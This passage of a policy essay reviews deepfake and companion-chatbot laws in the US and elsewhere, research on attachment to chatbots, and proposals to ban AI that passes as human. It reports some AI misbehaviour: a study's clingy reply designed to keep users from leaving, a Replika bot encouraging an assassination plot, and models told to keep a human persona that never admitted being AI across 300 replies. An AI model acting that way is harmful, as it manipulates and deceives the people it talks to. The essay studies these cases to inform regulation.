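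The two American measures also treat the making of an image differently. TAKE IT DOWN punishes publication and threats to publish, so it doesn't reach someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private. The DEFIANCE Act would let a victim sue over production alone if the maker knew, or recklessly ignored, that she hadn't consented and was likely to be harmed. She might still have no claim over the secret deepfake that Kirkpatrick discusses, which nobody but its maker will ever see, because the bill requires actual or likely harm. Successful plaintiffs could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

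The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, but the House hasn't voted on it. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reports that an earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but expired in the House, and that the Grok images prompted lawmakers to push for it again. The bill was stalled on 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, spoke there of having "your body exposed without your consent". According to Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

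### Voices and faces in other settings

Suppose a company clones the voice of the famous singer from the sleep supplement advertisement and releases an album with "AI vocals" printed on the cover. Her fans know that she didn't record it, but some buy it instead of her own new album. Film studios could likewise use a labelled replica of an actor instead of hiring him. Rothman lists lost work, lower pay and lost licensing income among the harms of unauthorised deepfakes, and warns that performers may have less reason to create performances.

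Human imitators have always competed with the people they imitate, so competition alone doesn't prove that anyone has been wronged. A stronger argument for a right over one's voice is that people should decide what their voices are used to sing, sell or endorse. This applies to a teacher as much as to a famous singer. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already reflects this argument, as Rothman notes, because liability under it depends on consent rather than deception.

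New York's law on digital replicas of dead performers has moved from disclosure to consent. Originally, a producer was liable only if the public was likely to think the use was authorised, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025, the state removed the requirement of deception, so heirs can object to a replica that misleads nobody.

In 2025, the Danish government proposed adding a comparable right to copyright law. It would let anyone, performer or not, object if someone shared a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with an exception for satire and parody.

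The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a nationwide right of this kind. As introduced in May, the bill gives every individual the right to authorise highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public could be sued, as could a company whose product is designed mainly to make such replicas of particular people. The maker of a general-purpose tool would be protected.

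The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June, and it then went to the full Senate. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That bill was probably the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn co-sponsors, since the DEFIANCE Act had already passed the Senate.

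### Replicas of the dead

In October 2025, OpenAI stopped users of its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. Few viewers can have believed that King had recorded them, because he died in 1968 and Sora put a visible watermark on its videos.

It is harder to say whom such videos harm. Rothman points out that the dead can't suffer direct personal injuries, but relatives may be distressed to see someone they loved reanimated against his wishes. Living people may also care what others will do with their faces after they die, much as they care about their wills.

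The dead cannot consent, so the law usually requires consent from their heirs. Heirs may know what a dead actor would have wanted, but they may also agree because they need the money. Under the NO FAKES Act as introduced, the right to authorise digital replicas of a person would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, but only if they had recently authorised some public use of the person's voice or likeness. A family that kept licensing a dead singer for advertisements could therefore keep the right for decades, while a family that allowed no public use would lose it after ten years. Requiring use makes sense for a property right, but less sense if the aim is to respect the dead person's wishes.

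### Consent and disclosure

Labelling a sexual video as AI-generated, however clearly, cannot make up for the lack of consent from the person it depicts. An adult film performer might make and sell an AI-generated sexual video of herself, and a stranger might make an identical one without asking her. If both are clearly labelled, viewers believe the same thing about them, but only the stranger's video wrongs her, because she did not consent to it.

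Rothman analyses deepfakes by asking whether the person shown authorised them and whether they deceive the public. Considering the two questions together shows what disclosure rules and prohibitions can each do.

| | Viewers think it is real | Viewers know it is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| The person agreed | Viewers may be harmed, and a label helps | Usually harmless |
| The person did not agree | Viewers and the person shown may both be harmed, and a label helps mainly the viewers | The person shown may still be harmed, and only a consent rule helps |

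Disclosure still matters when the person has agreed, for example if a singer licenses a clone of her voice and the company sells the album as her own performance. Rothman criticises recent legislation for paying too little attention to deceptive deepfakes, and says some of it even encourages people to make them. A law that lets people license their voices gives companies a reason to buy licences, and those companies may prefer not to tell the audience.

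Consent is also worth less if people give it under pressure or without knowing what they are agreeing to. An unknown actor might sign away control of his face to get his first part. The proposed NO FAKES Act tries to limit this by letting living people license a replica for no more than ten years, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. Licences for minors would last at most five years and need a court's approval. None of these conditions would apply to licences under a union agreement on replicas. The bill doesn't let people assign the right itself during their lifetime.

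### Satire, biography and news

A right to refuse is dangerous if it lets people control what others say about them. A senator could block a parody of himself, and a film-maker who wanted to recreate a dead dictator's speeches would need permission from the dictator's family. Rothman accepts that the law should allow some unauthorised deepfakes, particularly those that deceive nobody and offer political commentary or tell stories about historical events.

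As introduced, the NO FAKES Act makes exceptions for replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if they are relevant to the subject. It also allows them in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and it allows fleeting or negligible uses. Documentaries and biographical works may use a replica to portray a person as himself, even with some fictionalisation. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit material, so a maker couldn't excuse a pornographic deepfake of a politician by calling it satire.

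Disclosure matters again under the exception for documentaries and biographies, which doesn't apply if the replica creates the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. A director who recreates a lost radio interview with a dead novelist could therefore need a clear notice to stay within the exception, but a notice alone wouldn't excuse a new advertisement in the novelist's voice.

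The exceptions leave some cases unclear. The Talarico ad criticises a politician's real tweets, which is the sort of speech the commentary exception protects. But it also adds apparently invented remarks, and the exception covers only "bona fide" commentary consistent with the public interest. A court could reasonably decide either way, and a campaign might not know whether its ad was lawful until long after the election.

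Platforms may remove a replica before a court has ruled on it. Under the NO FAKES Act, a platform that receives a valid complaint can protect itself from liability by removing the replica promptly, and it has little to gain from defending a stranger's parody. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents a new counter-notice procedure as a protection for free speech because it lets users contest a removal. TAKE IT DOWN creates a similar incentive, because it protects platforms that remove material in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful. The risk to speech is smaller there, since the Act covers only intimate images, which satirists rarely need to publish. Under a general right over voice and likeness, however, a complaint could keep a lawful political parody offline during the week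 when people most wanted to see it.

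## Does knowing that a companion is a machine prevent emotional harm?

In experiments, people become attached to chatbots even though they know they are talking to software. It is less certain whether attachment makes people lonelier or less healthy, and whether repeated reminders would help if it does. Some US states have nevertheless gone beyond requiring disclosure and restricted how chatbots may behave with children.

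### How attachment forms without a false belief

Suppose Maya, who is 17, has just changed schools and talks every night to a companion called Leo. She learned from the app's first screen that Leo was an AI and has never doubted it. Leo mentions her brother by name, asks how her chemistry test went and always replies within seconds. If she comes to depend on these conversations, it won't be because she mistook Leo for a person.

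Knowing that Leo is software may even bring her closer to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, human or not.

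People can also know what a machine is and still respond to it socially. Psychologists have long observed that people are polite to computers. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that someone programmed the chatbot but still attribute intentions to it. Jeannie Marie Paterson, a professor at Melbourne Law School cited in Tech Policy Press, thinks users may never fully abandon the idea that a companion is "authentic or real". Maya could correctly call Leo software in a survey and still feel guilty about closing the app early.

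Companies can design chatbots to exploit such feelings. In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. One of the replies the researchers tested was, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A banner identifying the chatbot as AI wouldn't contradict this message. It might even make "I exist solely for you" more plausible, since a company could build software solely for one user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions chatbots that seem to need a daily visit, and others that unlock new abilities for people who use them often.

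### Experiments on attachment and loneliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied how warmly a chatbot behaved while everyone knew it was AI. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from a formal and distant one to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. They randomly assigned each of 2,026 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

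The warm versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used them felt about 10 points more understood than those who used the cold versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also more inclined to see the AI as a friend, although participants on average still considered it a tool. Most continued to believe that AI isn't truly conscious. The difference in attachment therefore came from the researchers' changes to the chatbot's behaviour, and a notice that it was AI would have been equally true of all five versions.

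Participants' pleasure in the chatbot faded faster than their attachment to it. After the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Their sadness at parting grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues classed 23.4% of participants as showing signs of developing dependency, because they increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less. This pattern is a warning sign, not a diagnosis of addiction. The researchers estimate that for every 20 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

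Despite all this, the warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.10 standard deviations to a gain of 0.06, so a large average effect over a month is unlikely. The experiment can't rule out serious harm to a few people, or harm that takes longer to develop. All the participants were adults, so Maya might react differently.

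Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant overall effect on social health. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. The more people wanted company, the more human qualities they tended to attribute to Replika, and those who attributed more reported a bigger impact on their relationships, though the main measure counted both good and bad effects. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the study. But Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to the chatbot, and those who seek one out may be more likely to depend on it.

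In these trials, companions don't clearly make people more or less lonely. *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes an experiment with nearly 300 first-term students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked to a very supportive chatbot, and others wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. So even if talking to Leo every night does Maya no direct harm, she might still lose something, because she could have spent that time getting to know her classmates.

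An experiment with ordinary AI assistants suggests that AI can make people lonelier even without an emotional bond. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants had used it mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked people for help instead. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing small requests to colleagues and friends, telling them that it is AI does not address the cause.

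### What surveys can and can't show

Studies of people who choose companions for themselves report worse outcomes, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person largely accounted for the link.

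Chatbots may have taken the place of friends, but we can't tell which changed first because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who had fallen out with her friends would have had less company, felt worse and perhaps talked to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot caused none of it. The associations were also small, and 63% of the original participants didn't take part in the follow-up.

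*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves reported lower well-being. This could be because confiding leads to unhealthy attachment, or because unhappy people have more to confide.

A Gallup survey reported in November 2026 has the same limitation (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from the survey whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both.

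| Study | People | Random assignment? | Result for loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,026 adults, four weeks | Yes | No discernible difference between warm and cold chatbots |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, three weeks | Yes | No significant overall effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks without AI | Yes | Slightly less loneliness without AI |
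| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users, about a year | No | Sustained use went with lower well-being |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 | No | People with AI friends were lonelier |

The word "attachment" may overstate what researchers have found. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Legislators can act on the worst cases, which include suicides after long conversations with chatbots, without settling this question. But they can't assume that every user who is fond of a chatbot is being harmed.

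### Do repeated reminders help?

A reminder might help someone too absorbed in a conversation to think about what is producing the replies, or a young child or confused adult who never understood the first notice. Neuroscience News reports that researchers studying chatbot addiction suggested in-chat reminders that the bot isn't human. For users who had formed emotional attachments, though, building relationships with real people helped most.

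Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and fear that they could hurt some of them. Users who get support from a companion may also be sad that it isn't human. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, one participant described feeling sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Interrupting such a conversation with the notice "I am not human" would remind her of what is already upsetting her. The two researchers warn that, in extreme cases, a reminder that the companion exists in another reality could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

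This is a serious argument, but the paper is an opinion piece that infers the effects of reminders from research on how people feel about chatbots, not from a trial. In the earlier experiment, banners didn't reduce a flattering chatbot's influence, which makes it less likely that a reminder would loosen an attachment. However, that experiment measured influence during a conversation, not dependence over months.

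A reminder's effect probably depends on what it says and when it appears. "You have been talking for three hours" could get Maya to go to bed even if "Leo is not human" would not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and want researchers to find out when apps should pause them. A law that fixes the timing makes such adjustments harder.

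### From notices to duties of care

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help. Washington's will also prohibit chatbots from expressly claiming to be human.

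Ten of the laws add protections for minors. They commonly require reasonable measures to block sexual content, stop chatbots from offering rewards for more use, and prevent emotional manipulation. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, combines notices with other duties. As passed in 2025, it requires companies to give clear notice that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise take it for a human. They must always give this notice to users they know are minors. During a continuing conversation, they must also, by default, remind those minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent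 sexually explicit images, and they can't offer a companion without a protocol for suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

If Maya lived in California and talked to Leo for 40 minutes a night, she would never see the three-hour reminder. Many users who depend on a companion may return to it often without staying long. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, also sets a three-hour interval but applies it to adults as well. It also requires a notice when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day. The European Commission also expects periodic reminders where a system might lead users to become attached.

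According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a later California law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. These steps could reveal problems that no notice would address, such as how Leo is designed to reply when Maya tries to log off.

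### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen chatbot features for people under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051–B* (2026) defines the features by what a chatbot does at any point in a conversation.

| Concern | What a chatbot may not do with users under 18 |
|---|---|
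| How it presents itself | Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions; claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; present opinions or emotional appeals as its own; mislead minors about being a machine without feelings |
| How it holds their attention | Flatter them; ask unprompted questions about their emotions; use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago; put engagement before its own safety guardrails |
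| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce sexually explicit material |
| Anything similar | Use other features that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors |

The bill makes no exception for chatbots that disclose they are AI. Leo couldn't tell Maya that it had missed her, even beneath a banner saying that Leo has no feelings. Several of the restrictions have little to do with what she believes about Leo. Flattery may affect her whether she thinks it comes from a person or a program, and an unprompted question about her mood can draw her into a longer conversation either way.

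The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language and adapts its responses, which would include ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. This breadth makes sense because 68% of the people in the British trial who had used AI for company or emotional support had used general-purpose systems. The law exempts systems that companies provide solely for customer service, research, technical help or improving efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

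A company must check a user's age before offering her the restricted features, which are for adults only. It can't accept a ticked box as proof that she is over 18, though it can take her word that she is under 18. It must offer at least two ways to check, and one of them must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information it collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

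New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and any profits the company made from breaking the law. A court can also order the company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. Depending on how courts count violations, a company with thousands of teenage users could owe far more than it would under California's $1,000 minimum.

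### Vagueness, privacy and access

Critics argue that companies can't tell what the New York law forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a user asks a chatbot to compare two drafts of an essay and it replies "I think the second is stronger", a cautious lawyer might call that a personal opinion. Praise for the essay might count as flattery. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology firms, warned in June that the rule against encouraging isolation could stop chatbots from giving basic public health advice, such as telling a teenager with an infectious disease to stay at home.

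The attorney general can clarify these points by regulation, and a court would probably not fine a company for telling a sick child to stay in bed, but other problems are in the bill's text itself. Its limit on memory would stop a tutoring program from using what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from using Monday's conversation about suicide to interpret an ambiguous question on Wednesday. The bill has no exception for detecting a crisis, although New York's earlier law requires companies to have a procedure for doing so.

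The British trial gives some of the restrictions more support than others. Warm behaviour made people more attached, and conversations about emotional topics made them rely on the chatbot more than conversations about politics did. Memory of earlier conversations made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no discernible effect on their health. Attachment was highest with moderate warmth, because people found the most intense versions off-putting. This complicates the legislature's task, because mild friendliness resembles good manners and is much harder to identify than a claim to be alive.

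CCIA also argued that the law should protect only children under 13, so that teenagers keep access to tutoring and research tools, and warned that a ban could drive minors to unregulated foreign apps. Supporters reply that teenagers are also at risk. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Raine died by suicide at 16 after talking to ChatGPT, and his family alleges that those conversations led to his death. A law that protected only children under 13 would not have covered him. The warning about foreign apps is harder to dismiss, because an app that ignores the ban on unsafe features may also lack a procedure for users in crisis.

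The ban also restricts adults. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that the governor's office says the banned features are off limits to any user whose age is unchecked. A 70-year-old widower who wants his AI companion to remember last week's conversation about his wife must therefore prove his age or go without that feature. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of the bill, objecting to its age checks and broad definitions.

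Supporters such as Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, say that companies can check ages while protecting privacy. The duties to delete data and offer alternatives help, but the guarantee is limited. A company could satisfy it with a face scan, which needs no government identification but still requires the widower to show his face. Some adults will refuse, particularly those who tell a companion things they would tell nobody else.

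### How to find out what works

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because the worst harms are severe and companies haven't shown enough commitment to preventing them voluntarily. It also recommends reviewing the effects of such laws once in force.

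Reminders would be easy to test in a randomised trial. An app could show some adult users a reminder that the companion isn't human, others a suggestion to take a break, and a third group only the opening notice. SB 243 combines the first two messages, so researchers who copied its wording couldn't separate their effects. Researchers would compare loneliness, time with other people, sleep and distress over several months. They would need to report results for isolated users separately, since an average could hide harm to them. They would also need a plan for stopping the trial if distress rose.

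Such a trial would have to be large. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI altogether reduced loneliness only slightly, so a reminder would probably have an even smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. A popular app could recruit that many in a day, but a university would struggle to. Even a trial of that size would be too small to show an effect on suicide, which is much rarer than loneliness.

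New York's ban allows a different test because it stops protecting Maya on her 18th birthday. Researchers could compare New Yorkers just below that age with those just above it, before and after January 2027, and with people of the same ages in a state without a similar ban. They should survey young people directly instead of relying only on the companies' records. If teenagers like Maya left Leo for an unregulated app, Leo's owner would record a sharp fall in teenage use, but those teenagers might be no less dependent on a chatbot than before.

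From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report their number of crisis referrals each year. These counts will be hard to interpret on their own. They could rise because more users are in danger or because the software has become better at recognising them. It would help to know how many users in danger the software missed and what happened to those it referred. Companies could estimate the number missed by having clinicians review a random sample of conversations, if users agreed, but learning what happened after a referral would require following people after they had left the app.

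## Should AI be forbidden to pass as human at all?

New York's ban will stop chatbots from posing as human to people under 18. Some writers want to outlaw AI that passes as human in any setting. Their main argument is that such AI damages trust. That argument supports a strict disclosure duty better than it supports a ban on humanlike AI that people know to be artificial.

### Counterfeit people

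The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for a ban in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. He wanted the law to punish anyone who makes or passes along "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that can pass for real people online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

Dennett compared AI that passes as human to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and makes other shopkeepers suspicious of genuine notes. He expected fake people to make everyone suspicious in a similar way, even if we learned how to expose them. He also worried about democracy, which depends on voters' informed consent. Systems that exploit people's fears could talk voters into harmful policies or drive them to stop paying attention.

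According to Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Dennett's essay amplified concerns that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had already raised. In July 2023, Harari too compared fake people to fake money and called for prison sentences, as Fortune reported in *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail* (2023).

In a later essay, reprinted in Tony's *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (2024), Harari adds an argument about political debate. Someone who argues about abortion with a propaganda bot that she takes for a human wastes her time, because the bot can't be persuaded, and whatever she reveals about herself helps it to sway her. Harari concludes that "if a bot pretends to be human, it should be banned".

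### Does the argument support a ban?

Harari and Dennett both use the language of prohibition, but they would allow much of what they want to ban if it were truthfully labelled. Harari would welcome AI systems in classrooms and clinics if they identify themselves. Dennett proposed a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. Phones and computers would detect the watermark and interrupt fake messages with a warning, and anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties".

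The comparison with money supports the same conclusion. Toy banknotes are legal because nobody mistakes them for real ones, and a chatbot that everyone recognises as software isn't counterfeit either. A forged note also becomes worthless once someone exposes it, but a chatbot's advice about a tax return may be just as good after the user learns that it came from software.

A ban on passing as human would differ from a disclosure duty when a notice fails. Suppose the mattress company's chatbot, Emma, opens with a clear notice that a hurried customer doesn't read. The company has met its disclosure duty, but Emma has still passed as human, so a ban could make the company liable. Legislators would probably think this unfair and add a defence for companies that give reasonable notice, which would turn the ban into a disclosure duty.

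*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems answer questions about their identity, included a survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. But about 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service, and few involved fraud or impersonation. Doubts about a helpdesk agent do not show that people distrust strangers in general, so the wider loss of trust that Dennett feared remains a prediction.

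Disclosure doesn't address every fear, however. Harari describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a Replika chatbot that encouraged him. Replika's users normally know they are talking to software, so a rule against pretending to be human would probably have made no difference. To prevent that kind of harm, the law would have to restrict what a chatbot may say or do.

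Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own philosophy undercut his argument. He had long held that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs if this helps to predict its behaviour, so they asked why a predictable chatbot should count as a counterfeit person. Others replied that he never equated having beliefs with being a person. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on settling this, because a company that calls its chatbot a human is lying whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

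### Three different rules

Calls for a ban often combine several rules. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, takes up Dennett's proposal and asks for a federal law against presenting machine output as human. He also wants to stop chatbots from using the first person and to require living people's consent for deepfakes of them, except in obvious parody. But a ban on the first person would rule out "I am an AI", which is about the clearest disclosure a chatbot can make.

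Apart from deepfakes of particular people, these proposals involve three rules, each of which covers cases that the others miss.

| Rule | A case that only this rule covers |
|---|---|
| Ban on falsely claiming to be human | A bank's plain text assistant opens with a notice that it is AI. Half an hour later, a customer asks whether she is talking to a person, and it says yes. |
| Duty to volunteer that one is AI | An account called user4471 posts dry arguments against rent control on a forum for months. It never describes itself, and nobody asks. |
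| Ban on humanlike design | A video companion has a lifelike face and sighs when its user is sad. A banner identifies it as AI throughout, and it confirms this whenever anyone asks. |

Harari worries about bots like the forum account, which a ban on false claims would not cover. The duty to volunteer that an account is a bot does cover it, but California's bot law imposes that duty only on some bots that sell things or seek votes. The European Commission's reading of Article 50 combines the first two rules.

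A Tennessee bill, as introduced in December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony, one of the state's most serious classes of crime, to knowingly train AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". National Law Review warned that this would criminalise mainstream features of almost every major chatbot. Another clause covered AI that interacts in ways that make people feel they could become friends with it (PPC Land, 2026). Neither clause made an exception for AI that discloses it is AI. Legislators later replaced the whole proposal. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), the version that became law in May 2026 only orders a study of AI, due by 31 January 2027.

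China has adopted a milder form of the third rule. Its July 2026 regulations let companies offer adults companions that are disclosed as AI, but forbid systems from encouraging addictive use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Companies must send users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up if they detect signs of dependency. China bans virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports.

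### Washington's ban on claiming to be human

Washington's law on companion chatbots applies the first rule to users of any age. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. They must also take "reasonable measures" to stop it from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

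An earlier draft, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, said operators "must prohibit and prevent" such claims, without mentioning reasonable measures. Since nobody can guarantee what a language model will say, one stray reply could have put an operator in breach. Under the final text, an operator can defend itself by showing that it trained and tested the chatbot properly, though the law doesn't say how much testing is enough. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, objected to vague requirements in the bill and called for objective ones that companies can test.

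The ban also wouldn't stop a chatbot from dodging the question of whether it is human. In tests reported in *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), one replied, "That's kinda deep for me." A companion might also claim to have feelings without claiming to be human. Oregon's law addresses this for minors by requiring measures against false claims of being "human or sentient", according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

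Washington's law covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It generally exempts customer service bots that don't do this, so Emma could claim to be human to a customer in Seattle without breaking it, though general consumer law might still apply. Breaking the companion law counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, and individuals can sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

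### When is it useful to pass as human?

A general ban would prohibit some beneficial impersonation. For example, a phone company might run an AI "grandfather" that keeps scammers talking so they have less time for real victims, which works only as long as they think it is human. And if the ban required websites to prove that none of their users were bots, they might demand identification from everyone, including a woman who posts anonymously about leaving a violent husband.

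Accessibility tools raise a different problem. A man who has lost his speech to illness may type his words and have software say them in a natural voice. He is still the one speaking, and a duty to announce the software would make him reveal his disability on every call. A rule could exempt him by applying only when software chose the words. The Tennessee bill would not have made this distinction, since it covered anyone who trained AI to simulate a human voice.

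This test is harder to apply when a person and a machine write together. Bukingolts gives the example of a professional who has AI draft emails to colleagues in her style. If she reads and corrects each one, it is fair to call the message hers, but if the software answers while she sleeps, her colleagues are dealing with AI. She might instead approve 200 drafts an hour with barely a glance, and a regulator who saw only the emails couldn't tell which of these had happened.

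Researchers sometimes need to delay telling participants that they are talking to an AI. In *Who are you?* (2026), participants talked separately to a man and to an AI built to impersonate him, without knowing that AI was involved. A facilitator watched the AI's sessions and could stop them if it revealed private information about other people. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had suspected AI and then told them the truth. A flat ban would forbid such a study. It would also forbid experiments like the one that measured how disclosure affects sales, because the researchers had to compare customers who knew they were talking to an AI with customers who didn't. An exception for research could require ethical review and a prompt debrief.

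Fiction needs an exception too, because a user may ask a companion to play a sea captain who insists he is human. Washington's text doesn't provide one, although a court might find it reasonable to let the captain stay in character. Gausen and colleagues suggest a workable rule that would let a chatbot answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because it can play that role, but require it to tell the truth if the user sincerely asks whether it is human. Sincerity is hard to recognise, however, because a user playing another character in the story might ask the captain the same question.

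### Would anyone obey?

Critics of a ban expect honest companies to obey it and fraudsters to ignore it. Commercial models don't reliably stop a romance scammer either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers put each of five questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to every model 20 times. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from AI.

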